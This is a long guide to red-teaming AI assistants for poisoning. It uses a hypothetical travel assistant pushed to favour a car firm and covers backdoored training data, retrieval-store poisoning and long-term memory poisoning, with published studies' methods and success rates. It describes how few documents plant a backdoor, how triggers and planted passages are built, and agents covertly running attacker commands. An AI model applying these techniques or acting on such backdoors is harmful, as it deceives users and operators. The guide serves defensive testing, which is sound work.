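1. **What did someone write, and why?** If nobody intended the effect, report an error. If the content includes a command that the model followed, record prompt injection as the method and carry on.
2. **How long did it last?** If it affected only the answer for which the model read it, it is not poisoning. If it affected later turns or later sessions, go to the next question.
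3. **What removes it?** File it as session state if a new thread is enough, long-term memory if someone must delete records that the agent wrote, and a retrieval store if someone must delete a document and update the index. If only retraining or replacing the model would work, it is training-data poisoning or tampering with the model itself. If someone must restore a tool or a configuration file, use a supply-chain heading.

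When a finding needs more than one of these repairs, the report should list them all, because an engineer who makes only one will leave part of the attack in place.

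## Testing for poisoned training data

If transcripts favouring Corvane Cars got into the travel assistant's fine-tuning data, a tester has to look for the preference in the model's behaviour, its weights as a whole or its training data.

The easiest test is to ask the assistant many questions and look for suspicious answers. This can reveal poisoning but can't rule it out.

### What 300 clean answers can show

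Suppose a red team sends the assistant 300 varied prompts and gets no bad answers. If the prompts were independent random draws and the assistant failed on a share *p* of such prompts, the chance of getting no bad answers would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives nearly the same limit.

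This is a loose bound, since an assistant that handles 10,000 requests a month could still fail on nearly 100 of them. More importantly, it applies only to prompts like those the team tried, and an attacker will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to type. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 300 random prompts have a 0.03% chance of including it. The team would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. If the trigger is the name of a small airport that appears in none of the 300 prompts, the 1% figure doesn't cover it. Tools that use misinformation questions as a stand-in for a poisoning test also miss triggers that don't appear in their questions.

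Testers can sometimes set off a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained backdoors into several models and then tried fragments of the trigger. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, planted a backdoor triggered by various names for Joe Biden, and found that mentioning Donald Trump or Barack Obama could set it off too. However, an attacker can train the model further to ignore partial or similar triggers.

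Four other tests need more access or more money, but they produce evidence that a chat window can't.

| Test | Access needed | Cost | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training matched models | Control of a training run | Highest: at least two runs, and more to rule out chance | These documents cause this behaviour with this training recipe | This number and style of document failed, though others may work |
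| Searching a finished model | The weights, and for some methods a trusted model to compare them with | Moderate: many model runs, or a short fine-tune | A backdoor, if the suspected trigger works when tried; otherwise only an oddity | The method found no backdoor of the kind it can detect |
| Planting marked documents | The same write access as an attacker, plus a way to search the final dataset | Low: mostly staff time | The route into the data is open | Those documents did not get through that version of the pipeline |
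| Testing a fine-tuning service | A customer account | Fees for at least two fine-tuning jobs | The service will train a backdoor into a model from a customer's poisoned file | That attempt failed, for reasons the customer may not see |

### Training matched models

Training a model with the poison and another without it is the only one of these tests that directly shows cause and effect. It goes as follows:

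1. Choose a trigger, a harmless target behaviour and a measure of success.
2. Write the poisoned documents, and keep back some test prompts that appear in none of them.
3. Train one model on the normal data plus the poison and another on the normal data alone, with the same settings. Repeat with different random seeds.
4. Give both models the test prompts with the trigger, without it, and with a similar-looking string.

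The behaviour should appear only in the poisoned model, and only when the input contains the trigger. If the clean model shows it too, the trigger string itself probably causes the behaviour, even without poisoning. If the poisoned model misbehaves without the trigger, the poisoning has damaged the model more generally.

A developer can run this test during pretraining, but the travel firm could realistically run it only on its own fine-tuning set. Even small pretraining runs need powerful hardware. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) needed about nine hours on four server nodes of Nvidia H100 chips for each 1.3-billion-parameter model in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

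Three older papers shaped this research. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could poison pretraining data by buying up web domains or editing Wikipedia. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used fine-tuning to insert backdoors that persisted through safety training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues inserted backdoors during pretraining by poisoning 0.1% of the data, and found that some survived the later training stages.

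A fixed percentage sounds reassuring for large models, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is still a huge amount of text.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a certain percentage of the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, ran the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time.

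They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, which aims to produce the best model for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

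The planted behaviour was a kind of denial of service, in which the model produces gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

To measure success, the team had the models continue 300 passages that were not in the training data, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the continuations' perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded.

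The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest dataset would have required about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

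The team also tested a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. To use less compute, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its training. Again, the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the data. The model seldom reacted to strings similar to the trigger, so a tester who tried only such strings would probably have missed the backdoor. Training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps weakened the backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned samples.

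These results do not show that the attack would work on a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, so they don't know whether the gibberish backdoor would have survived it. They tested only simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and placed the poison in the dataset themselves. The threshold for this attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, and developers should not treat 250 as a safety limit for other attacks.

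### Larger models, agents and brand preferences

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English-French models that the developers poisoned on purpose so that other researchers could study them. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that switches the output to French or German. The triggers worked more than 98% of the time in the models with 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. This shows that pretraining poison can work in a model nearly twice as large as the largest one Souly and colleagues trained. But the developers used 25,600 samples per trigger, so the result doesn't show whether 250 would have been enough.

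Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed two of the open questions by testing a more dangerous behaviour and a full post-training process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean data to train each model as a command-line agent, with example answers, human preferences and finally reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server.

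They compared two styles of poison. Demonstrations were fake chat transcripts in which an assistant sees the trigger and issues the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as a note on a software change, that stated the rule as a fact. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in a user's request. With 0.1% of the data poisoned with declarations, the largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of prompts containing such a path. With the same share of demonstrations, it did so for 3.2%. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in an unrelated task, the rate with declarations was 10.5%.

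These percentages overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. That measure is reasonable for an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly. The controls are more convincing, since clean models never issued the command, even with the trigger present, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was missing from the same tasks.

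The success rate also rose with model size. With the file-path trigger, it was 13.1% for the smallest agent, then 51.9% and 92.7% for the larger ones. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. The backdoor barely showed after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the chat format, but it emerged during fine-tuning on clean examples. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor.

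There is little evidence on lower doses. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues trained that model only once, and a run with 20 times as many documents had a rate of 0.8%, so chance clearly affects the results. They did not test low doses with the more effective file-path trigger. Still, 2,500 documents is ten times what Souly and colleagues needed, and the effect was very weak, so their figure of 250 does not seem to apply to this attack.

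Graf and colleagues ran a test closer to the Corvane claim, trying to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, without any trigger. Their models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and they checked which company's name each model gave a higher probability in otherwise identical sentences. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction tuning of both models, the 19-point gap shrank to less than three points.

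Larger models lost more of the effect in tuning, which is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The difference is hard to explain because the two experiments differ in many ways. Clean tuning may have more influence on a general preference than on a behaviour tied to a trigger that is absent from the tuning data. Whatever the reason, a red team that has tested one planted behaviour knows little about whether tuning would remove another.

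### Searching a finished model

A firm that downloads a model from a public repository can't repeat its training, but it can examine the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for this at Microsoft. It works in four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** The scanner prompts the model with only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing their own poisoned training examples.
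2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups the leaked texts and keeps the strings that keep coming up.
3. **Score each fragment as a possible trigger.** It puts the fragment in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to make the model process the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, become unusually certain of its output and depart from its normal answer.
4. **Try the best ten.** It flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

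The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and it caught 36. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when given a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the calculation used for the 300 probes, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. In the five fixed-sentence cases it missed, it had either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked the trigger below the top ten.

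The scanner needs no extra training, but it does need the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only through an API. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

The method also relies on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested backdoors added by fine-tuning, so the method may miss poison from pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), an analysis of the Gaperon models, warns that triggers planted in pretraining may work through the model's normal language machinery.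 If so, a search for abnormal activity inside the model could miss them.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead propose fine-tuning a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks at where they differ most.

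Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered one of the researchers' test backdoors. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant prompts, their method scored 0.78 for this backdoor and random order scored 0.18. For a backdoor triggered by a literal tag, the method scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for random order. The method needs some prompts that are close to the trigger, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups of these in their test set. A tester who doesn't know what to look for might not have such prompts.

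Researchers disagree about whether a tester can find a backdoor without knowing what it does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that this is impossible if the backdoor is well made. They reason that an ordinary model has countless trigger-like habits, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins by asking for it, and that only the attacker's goal makes one of them malicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner doesn't need to know what the backdoor does. Yet its last step measures either a fixed output or insecure code, so somebody still has to decide which changes in behaviour to look for. A scan for insecure code would probably miss a backdoor that makes an assistant recommend Corvane.

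For ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with matching clean ones. They gave the tester the weights and the attacker's goal, but no training data and no clean model to compare with. In one test, they tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger on about 150 prompts each, or about 3.6 million answers for one model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. This result overstates what a tester could do, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate at the right place in the prompt.

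Methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one and found generic jailbreaks instead. Some poisoned models had become so easy to manipulate that almost any string worked, and in one, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as a trigger. A string that produces bad behaviour therefore does not prove there is a backdoor, though a model this easy to manipulate is still suspect. TruthfulQA scores also moved by up to 10 percentage points in some poisoned models, while other benchmark scores hardly changed. Hu and colleagues did not use TruthfulQA, so their agents might have shown a similar shift. But Hughes and colleagues mostly used fine-tuning data that was 10% poison, a far higher share than Hu and colleagues used.

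Running a suspect model carries some risk if it can take actions. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that avoids this risk by comparing the suspect's weights with those of its base model. The method looks for a token that the fine-tuning has affected unusually strongly, compared with about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. In two small models, it ranked part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. To test whether an attacker could evade the method, Khilar then trained backdoors with a penalty for showing up in this measure. The method found none of these, and they still worked every time.

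Khilar also summarises mathematical proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test of the weights. Those proofs assume the attacker sets the weights directly. Someone who can only poison the training data has less control, and how well they could hide a backdoor is still an open question.

Monitoring a model's internal activity may help once the model is in use. Anthropic found that simple classifiers applied to this activity could almost perfectly separate prompts that set off its sleeper agents from harmless ones. But such a classifier can detect a trigger only when it appears in a prompt, so it does not help a tester guess the trigger.

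### Following marked documents through a data pipeline

Testers can also check separately whether poison can get into the training data at all, which usually takes fewer resources. The tester writes harmless documents, gives each a made-up phrase that appears nowhere else, and puts them where an attacker could. The developer then searches for the phrases after each stage of collection and filtering.

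At the travel firm, a tester could use a trial account to ask about an invented hotel in several chats, then check whether its name appears in the next fine-tuning set. If it does, trial-account chats can reach the training data, and the firm should delete the marked chats before training begins. The test doesn't show how the model would behave after being trained on them. If the name never appears, those chats were filtered out or not selected, but next month's chats might be included. An outsider who can't search the dataset could ask the finished model about the hotel, but a blank response would prove little because models don't memorise all their training data.

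Graf and colleagues estimated the odds that comments on public websites would get into training data. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use, and replaced existing comments with short questions and answers of their own. They then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They used archived pages because posting on real sites could have harmed the owners.

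Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. Planting text in advertisements would not work because the crawlers do not save it.

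The true odds could be lower, since some sites block bots in ways that an archived page doesn't reveal. They also depend on the developer's filters and on what the poison looks like. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed gibberish like that used by Souly and colleagues, but about two thirds of the false claims survived. A lie about a preferred supplier may therefore be harder to filter out than an attack that looks strange.

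*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes an unplanned, real-world test of a training-data pipeline. The researchers searched two releases of FineWeb, a public training dataset, for pages generated by Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of useless pages. The web crawls behind those releases had captured 36 maze pages, and one had made it into the dataset. The researchers also ran poison from published attacks through filters they had rebuilt, and it passed about as often as similar clean text. They conclude that developers need to check whether content is correct or where it came from, because filters for poor writing won't stop the poison.

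### Testing a fine-tuning service

Some providers let customers train a private version of the provider's model on examples they upload, but don't give them access to the weights. A tester with an account can still run a version of the matched experiment by uploading two files that contain the same clean examples, with a harmless backdoor added to one file. The tester notes whether the service rejects either file, then prompts both finished models with the trigger, without it, and with a similar string.

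Souly and colleagues planted two backdoors in GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public API. One switched the language of the answer, and the other made the model comply with harmful requests. A red team would normally choose the language switch, because it also shows that a backdoor can be planted but doesn't create a dangerous model. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data had little effect.

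They found the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks. So if the travel firm has a few hundred bad transcripts, it needs to find and remove them, because it can't count on good ones to offset them.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, and providers may have changed how they screen uploads, so a firm should run the test on the service it uses. A working backdoor would show that anyone who can edit the firm's training file can control part of the model's behaviour. It would not mean that the provider's own model is poisoned or that other customers are at risk.

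A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the provider may have removed the poisoned examples without telling the customer, or its training settings may have been too weak for the model to learn from them. To help tell these apart, the tester can upload a third file with the same number of examples, all teaching an obvious habit such as ending every answer with the name of an invented hotel. If the model doesn't learn even that, so few examples probably don't have much effect on it, and the tester should try again with more.

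## Testing for poisoned documents in retrieval stores

A tester can check, without training a model, whether a false line in the supplier list would mislead the travel assistant. They add the line to a copy of the retrieval store, ask a question and read the passages that the search returns. This shows whether the attack works and, if it doesn't, where it fails.

### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted document must meet. The search must return the document for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer once the document is in its context window (the generation condition). The attack fails if the Corvane line ranks 40th for a question about airport cars and the software gives the model only the top five passages. It also fails if the line ranks first but the model answers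 from the travel policy instead.

The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question ranks very high but contains no false claim, while a persuasive false paragraph may not resemble the question closely enough to rank high. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, which in the simplest version were the target question and a short false paragraph written by GPT-4.

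They also tried each part alone on Natural Questions, a public question set. The search returned the bare questions every time, but only 3% of answers changed to the attacker's. It returned about half of the false paragraphs, which changed 69% of answers, and 96% of the combined texts, which changed 97%. A tester who looked only at answers might see the 3% and wrongly conclude that the search had kept the planted texts out.

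Published figures are easy to misread in the same way. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) cites earlier work in which 10 planted passages, or 0.04% of a corpus, achieved a 98.2% retrieval success rate. That rate measures only the first condition, retrieval, and not how many answers changed.

### Measuring each condition

A test that separates the two conditions goes as follows:

1. **Write the questions.** Choose questions with one short correct answer, and pick a specific false answer for each before planting anything.
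2. **Copy the store twice.** Leave one copy clean as a control. Add the planted documents to the other through the normal import process, and check that they reach the index.
3. **Fix the settings.** Use the same search software, model, system prompt and number of retrieved passages for both copies.
4. **Ask every question of both copies.** Save the retrieved passages along with each answer.
5. **Insert the missed passages by hand.** Where the search did not return a planted passage, put it in the context window and ask again.

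Suppose a tester plants one passage for each of 100 questions. The search returns the planted passage for 60 questions, and the assistant gives the attacker's answer to 42 of those 60. The attack success rate is 42% overall and 70% when the search returns the planted passage. The overall rate is the retrieval rate multiplied by the success rate after retrieval (0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42).

If a better search returned the planted passage for only 30 questions, and the model still accepted 70% of the planted passages it read, the overall success rate would fall to 21%. It would also fall to 21% if the search stayed the same but the model accepted only 35%. The firm's engineers could not tell from the overall rate alone whether the search or the model had improved.

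The 70% comes only from questions where the search found the passage. The model might be harder or easier to fool on the other 40 questions, so the tester needs the fifth step.

Testing the clean store shows how often the assistant gives the attacker's answer without the poisoned documents. If it does so for 4 of the 42 questions, the tester can attribute only the other 38 to the attack. Such errors are plausible, since the system in *PoisonedRAG* answered only 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly before the attack.

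A 42% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 52% with 100 questions, and about 38% to 46% with 500. *ToxicRAG* (2026), for example, still uses 100 questions from each of three sets.

Automatic scoring adds some error too. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. For GPT-4, this gave a success rate of 97%, while a human check gave 92%. In one response that the automatic scoring counted as a success, GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", then named the real composer.

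### What PoisonedRAG found

Zou and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three public question sets. They planted five texts per question and set the search to return five passages. The Natural Questions store held about 2.7 million texts. Success rates ranged from 88% to 99% across eight models and the three sets, even though the attacker had no access to the search software or the model.

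A larger store gave little protection. The attack still succeeded for 95% of the Natural Questions items when the store held 21 million Wikipedia passages. A planted text only has to outrank the passages closest to the same question, and adding millions of passages on other subjects doesn't make that harder.

The share of retrieved passages that were planted mattered much more. The attack succeeded 48% of the time when one of the five passages was planted, 76% when two were, and 100% when all five were. The main experiment therefore gave the attacker an advantage, because there were as many planted texts as passages to be retrieved. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, success fell from 99% to 41% when the search returned 50 passages instead of five.

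*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The 48% result does not necessarily contradict this, because the four clean passages may not have contained the answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which compares 13 attacks and seven defences, also finds that attacks succeed less often when the store holds many texts with the correct answer. A fact that appears in only one of the travel firm's documents is probably an easier target than one repeated in ten.

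The system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions, and none of the answers changed. Routine quality checks would therefore be unlikely to reveal the attack. Other attacks respond to a trigger in the query, so a question set without the trigger would miss them too. AgentPoison attacks agents' memories and knowledge bases this way.

### Chunking, reranking and newer attacks

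Many products process documents more heavily than the system in *PoisonedRAG* did. They split long documents into chunks before indexing them, which can separate the part of a planted text that gets it retrieved from the part that misleads the model. Many also use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and picks the best few. *Confundo* (2026) warns that published attacks work mainly on documents too short to need splitting, so testers who reuse those attacks may get a false sense of security.

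*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a search that returned 100 candidates and a reranker that chose five. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined chunking with reranking. Both teams tested PoisonedRAG, and then each designed its own attack for the fuller pipeline. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions.

| Study and model | PoisonedRAG, simple search | PoisonedRAG, fuller pipeline | New attack, fuller pipeline |
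|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Llama3-8B | 72.6% | 34.8% | 72.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 35.6% | 83.4% |
| Nie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 93.1% | 14.8% | 91.5% |
| Nie and colleagues, GPT-4o | 88.2% | 13.3% | 92.2% |
| Nie and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 86.8% | 12.1% | 95.9% |

A red team that ran only PoisonedRAG against the fuller pipeline would wrongly conclude that the system was fairly safe. The test needs at least one attack adapted to the product's pipeline.

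The reranker may also have helped more in the first study than it would in an ordinary product. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 questions from the same kind of data. They also added the target question to every candidate passage, which cancelled the advantage PoisonedRAG gains from repeating the question.

The paper's own attack uses a confident, tightly focused false paragraph, then changes about 1% of its characters to raise the reranker's score. These changes require access to the reranker or a similar one. The attack succeeded for 63.0% of questions with Llama3-8B without the changes. It succeeded for 58.6% with the changes but only one planted document per question.

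Nie and colleagues wrote poisoned documents in which each chunk makes sense on its own. Their attack succeeded less often with smaller chunks, working 70% to 86% of the time at 128 characters, so a tester should use the same chunk size as the product.

Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because a response can contain both the correct answer and the attacker's. In their results for PoisonedRAG with a simple search, GPT-4o's responses contained the correct answer for 32.6% of questions and the attacker's for 88.2%. These add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the responses contained both. This is a milder failure than a confident wrong answer, because a traveller who sees two suppliers named may check the policy.

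The models in the table are well behind current ones, but a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, split a false claim across several documents and left the model to combine the parts. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and models that reasoned better were more vulnerable. *DenialRAG* (2026) compares five single-document attacks on eight models and finds that the most effective attack varies by model. A firm that changes its assistant's model should therefore repeat the test with several attacks.

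### Defences and the drop from 95% to 20%

Defences can act on the search or on what the model does with the results. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted passages reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries. Reranking cut this to 73.2%. Adding hybrid retrieval, which combines different search methods, lowered it to 67.3%, and the attack success rate was then 41.5%.

Yang and colleagues tested two defences that act after the search. RobustRAG, which processes retrieved passages separately before combining the results, reduced their attack's success rate from 72.2% to 69.2%. TrustRAG, which looks for suspicious clusters among the passages and tries to resolve contradictions, reduced it to 48.0%. However, the time to answer 100 questions rose from about 3 minutes to 25 with RobustRAG and 17 with TrustRAG.

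The security newsletter *Top GenAI security resources* (Sergey, 2026) reports a much larger improvement, in which filtering out unusual embeddings reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to 20%, but it does not describe the setup. The figures come from a home experiment by aminerj, who gives the details in the Hacker News discussion *Document poisoning in RAG systems*.

The attacker added three documents to a store of five. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that can run on an ordinary computer. According to daily.dev, a site that summarises technical articles, the planted documents made the model report false financial data. They presented the real figure as an error that the company had since corrected.

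aminerj calls the five-document store the "best case for the attacker". With only eight documents to search, the planted ones had little competition, so the 95% mostly measures the generation condition. Telling the model to be more careful with retrieved text reduced success only to 85%. The embedding filter, which checks documents before they enter the store, achieved the 20% on its own, and all five of the experiment's defences together achieved 10%.

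The filter looks for several documents that arrive together and have very similar embeddings. It would miss a single planted document, which Yang and colleagues showed can be enough for an attack. One commenter objected that comparing each new chunk with every stored chunk would become slow, but this seems manageable because vector databases are built to find close matches quickly. The commenter's other objection, that legitimate documents often overlap, is more serious, because a hotel chain might well send the travel firm 20 nearly identical brochures on the same day.

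The 20% figure is therefore a reason to try the filter, but it does not predict how well the filter would work in a large store. A tester should also count how many ordinary documents the filter blocks.

### A sandbox for retrieval tests

Planting false documents in a live store could mislead real travellers, so the test needs an isolated copy. OWASP's *GenAI Red Team Lab*, a companion to its red-teaming manual, includes RAG_local, a retrieval sandbox with mock versions of a vector database, a file store and a model's API. OWASP designed it for testing data poisoning and embedding inversion (reconstructing text from its embedding).

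In the lab's general layout, the attack tools run in one environment and the target application in a separate container. The tools send requests to the application's user interface, which passes them through an API to the application's logic, and the answers return the same way. Attacking through the interface tests the whole application, including its system prompt, not just the model.

Results from the mock components are weak evidence about the travel assistant. To learn about the real product, the tester would have to replace the mocks with the firm's own search software, chunking rules, reranker and model, and load a copy of its documents. Even then, sandbox tests can't reveal who can write to the live store. To check that, the tester can send marked documents through each import route, as with training data.

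## Testing long-term memory

A tester can add a document directly to a retrieval store, but the assistant writes its own long-term memory records. A test of the Corvane claim therefore has to check first whether the assistant saves the claim.

### The three-stage formula

An attack on long-term memory works only if the system stores the false record, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. The overall attack success rate is therefore a product:

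P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved if stored) × P(acted on if retrieved)

Suppose a tester tries 100 times to plant the Corvane claim. The assistant saves it 80 times. In 40 of those 80 cases, a later question brings the note into the context window, and in 28 of those 40 the assistant books Corvane. The three rates are 80%, 50% and 70%, and the overall rate is 28%.

Another tester might write the note straight into the database and force the software to retrieve it. The same assistant would then book Corvane 70% of the time. That figure is useful to an engineer who wants to know how the model responds to a bad note, but it is two and a half times the rate an attacker would achieve through the web page. Calling both numbers "attack success rate" in a report will mislead readers.

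The formula holds if the tester measures each rate only on the cases that passed the previous stage. Multiplying a storage rate from one study by an action rate from another gives only a guess, because the records one system saves may be easier or harder to act on than those the other saves.

In some products, a stage of the attack is almost certain to succeed. The retrieval rate is close to 1 if the software loads every saved note at the start of each session, and the storage rate is close to 1 if the software logs every conversation word for word.

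### Running the test

For the travel assistant, the test goes as follows:

1. **List everything that can cause a write.** This includes requests to remember something, a standing policy of saving useful facts, end-of-session summaries and saved procedures.
2. **Choose a route that a real attacker has.** Corvane can publish a web page but can't log in to the firm's database.
3. **Fill the memory.** Give the test account some ordinary notes, including a few about airport cars, and take a snapshot.
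4. **Plant the claim and end the session.** Have the assistant summarise the page as part of a normal task.
5. **Read the stored record.** Save its exact wording and note where the system put it.
6. **Open a clean session.** This is a new session that contains none of the attacker's messages and only what the system itself loads.
7. **Ask an unrelated-looking question.** A request for a car from the airport on Tuesday will do, with no mention of Corvane or of preferred suppliers.
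8. **Record what the system retrieved and what the assistant did.** Then restore the snapshot and repeat.

Ending the session matters because some systems save nothing until then. In *MemoryDojo*, for example, the agent writes to memory only after a session ends, and it searches memory before the next one begins. A tester who looked for the note halfway through the first session would wrongly conclude that the attack had failed.

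The wording of the record also matters. "Corvane's website says it is the preferred supplier" keeps the source of the claim, so a model may well treat it with caution, while "Corvane is the preferred supplier" drops the source. A tester who only checks whether "Corvane" appears in memory would count these as the same result.

In the last step, the tester should check the tool calls as well as the reply, because the assistant could tell the traveller that it has booked the usual company while sending the order to Corvane. Even if the assistant books with Corvane, the tester needs separate controls to show that the note caused it.

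Two studies of OpenClaw follow the same two-session pattern. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes tests on a live agent with access to services such as Gmail and Stripe. The poisoning happens in one session and the harmful action in another. In *ZoneClaw* (2026), an attack counts only if the stored content affects a later, harmless task whose instructions contain no attacker text.

The *ZoneClaw* attacks also put the planted text where the agent had to look to do its task, and gave it a reason to store the claim. Testers should do the same. If the false claim is on a page unrelated to the task, a low storage rate may only reflect a poorly designed test.

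### What the attacker can reach

Published success rates depend heavily on the access that the researchers gave the attacker.

An attacker with direct access can write to the memory store itself. The attacker could be an employee, a company that hosts the database, or someone with stolen credentials. The storage rate is then 100% by design, so the test measures only retrieval and action.

An attacker with query-only access chats with the agent like any other user and gets it to save something harmful to its memory. This endangers other people only if they share that memory with the attacker.

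An attacker with indirect access places text in a web page, email or file that the agent reads for somebody else, and never talks to the agent. Corvane and anyone who knows a traveller's email address have this kind of access.

The *MemPoison* benchmark suggests that a red team will understate the risk if it plants every memory by typing into the chat, which is the quickest method. The benchmark's planted memories moved the answers of ten undefended agents towards the attacker's target 55% to 67% of the time, and those that arrived through tool results or other agents did so more often than those from user input.

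### Direct access: AgentPoison

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker direct access to each agent's memory or knowledge base. They attacked an agent that plans driving manoeuvres, one that answers multi-step questions and one that looks up health records. They added 20 malicious records to the driving agent's memory of about 23,000 experiences, four to the question-answering agent's knowledge base of 10,000 passages, and two to the health agent's memory, which they had first filled with 700 experiences.

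Each malicious record contained a trigger of a few tokens. The researchers chose the trigger so that any query containing it would have an embedding very close to those of the malicious records and unlike those of normal queries. Queries with the trigger therefore retrieved the malicious records, while queries without it worked almost as well as before.

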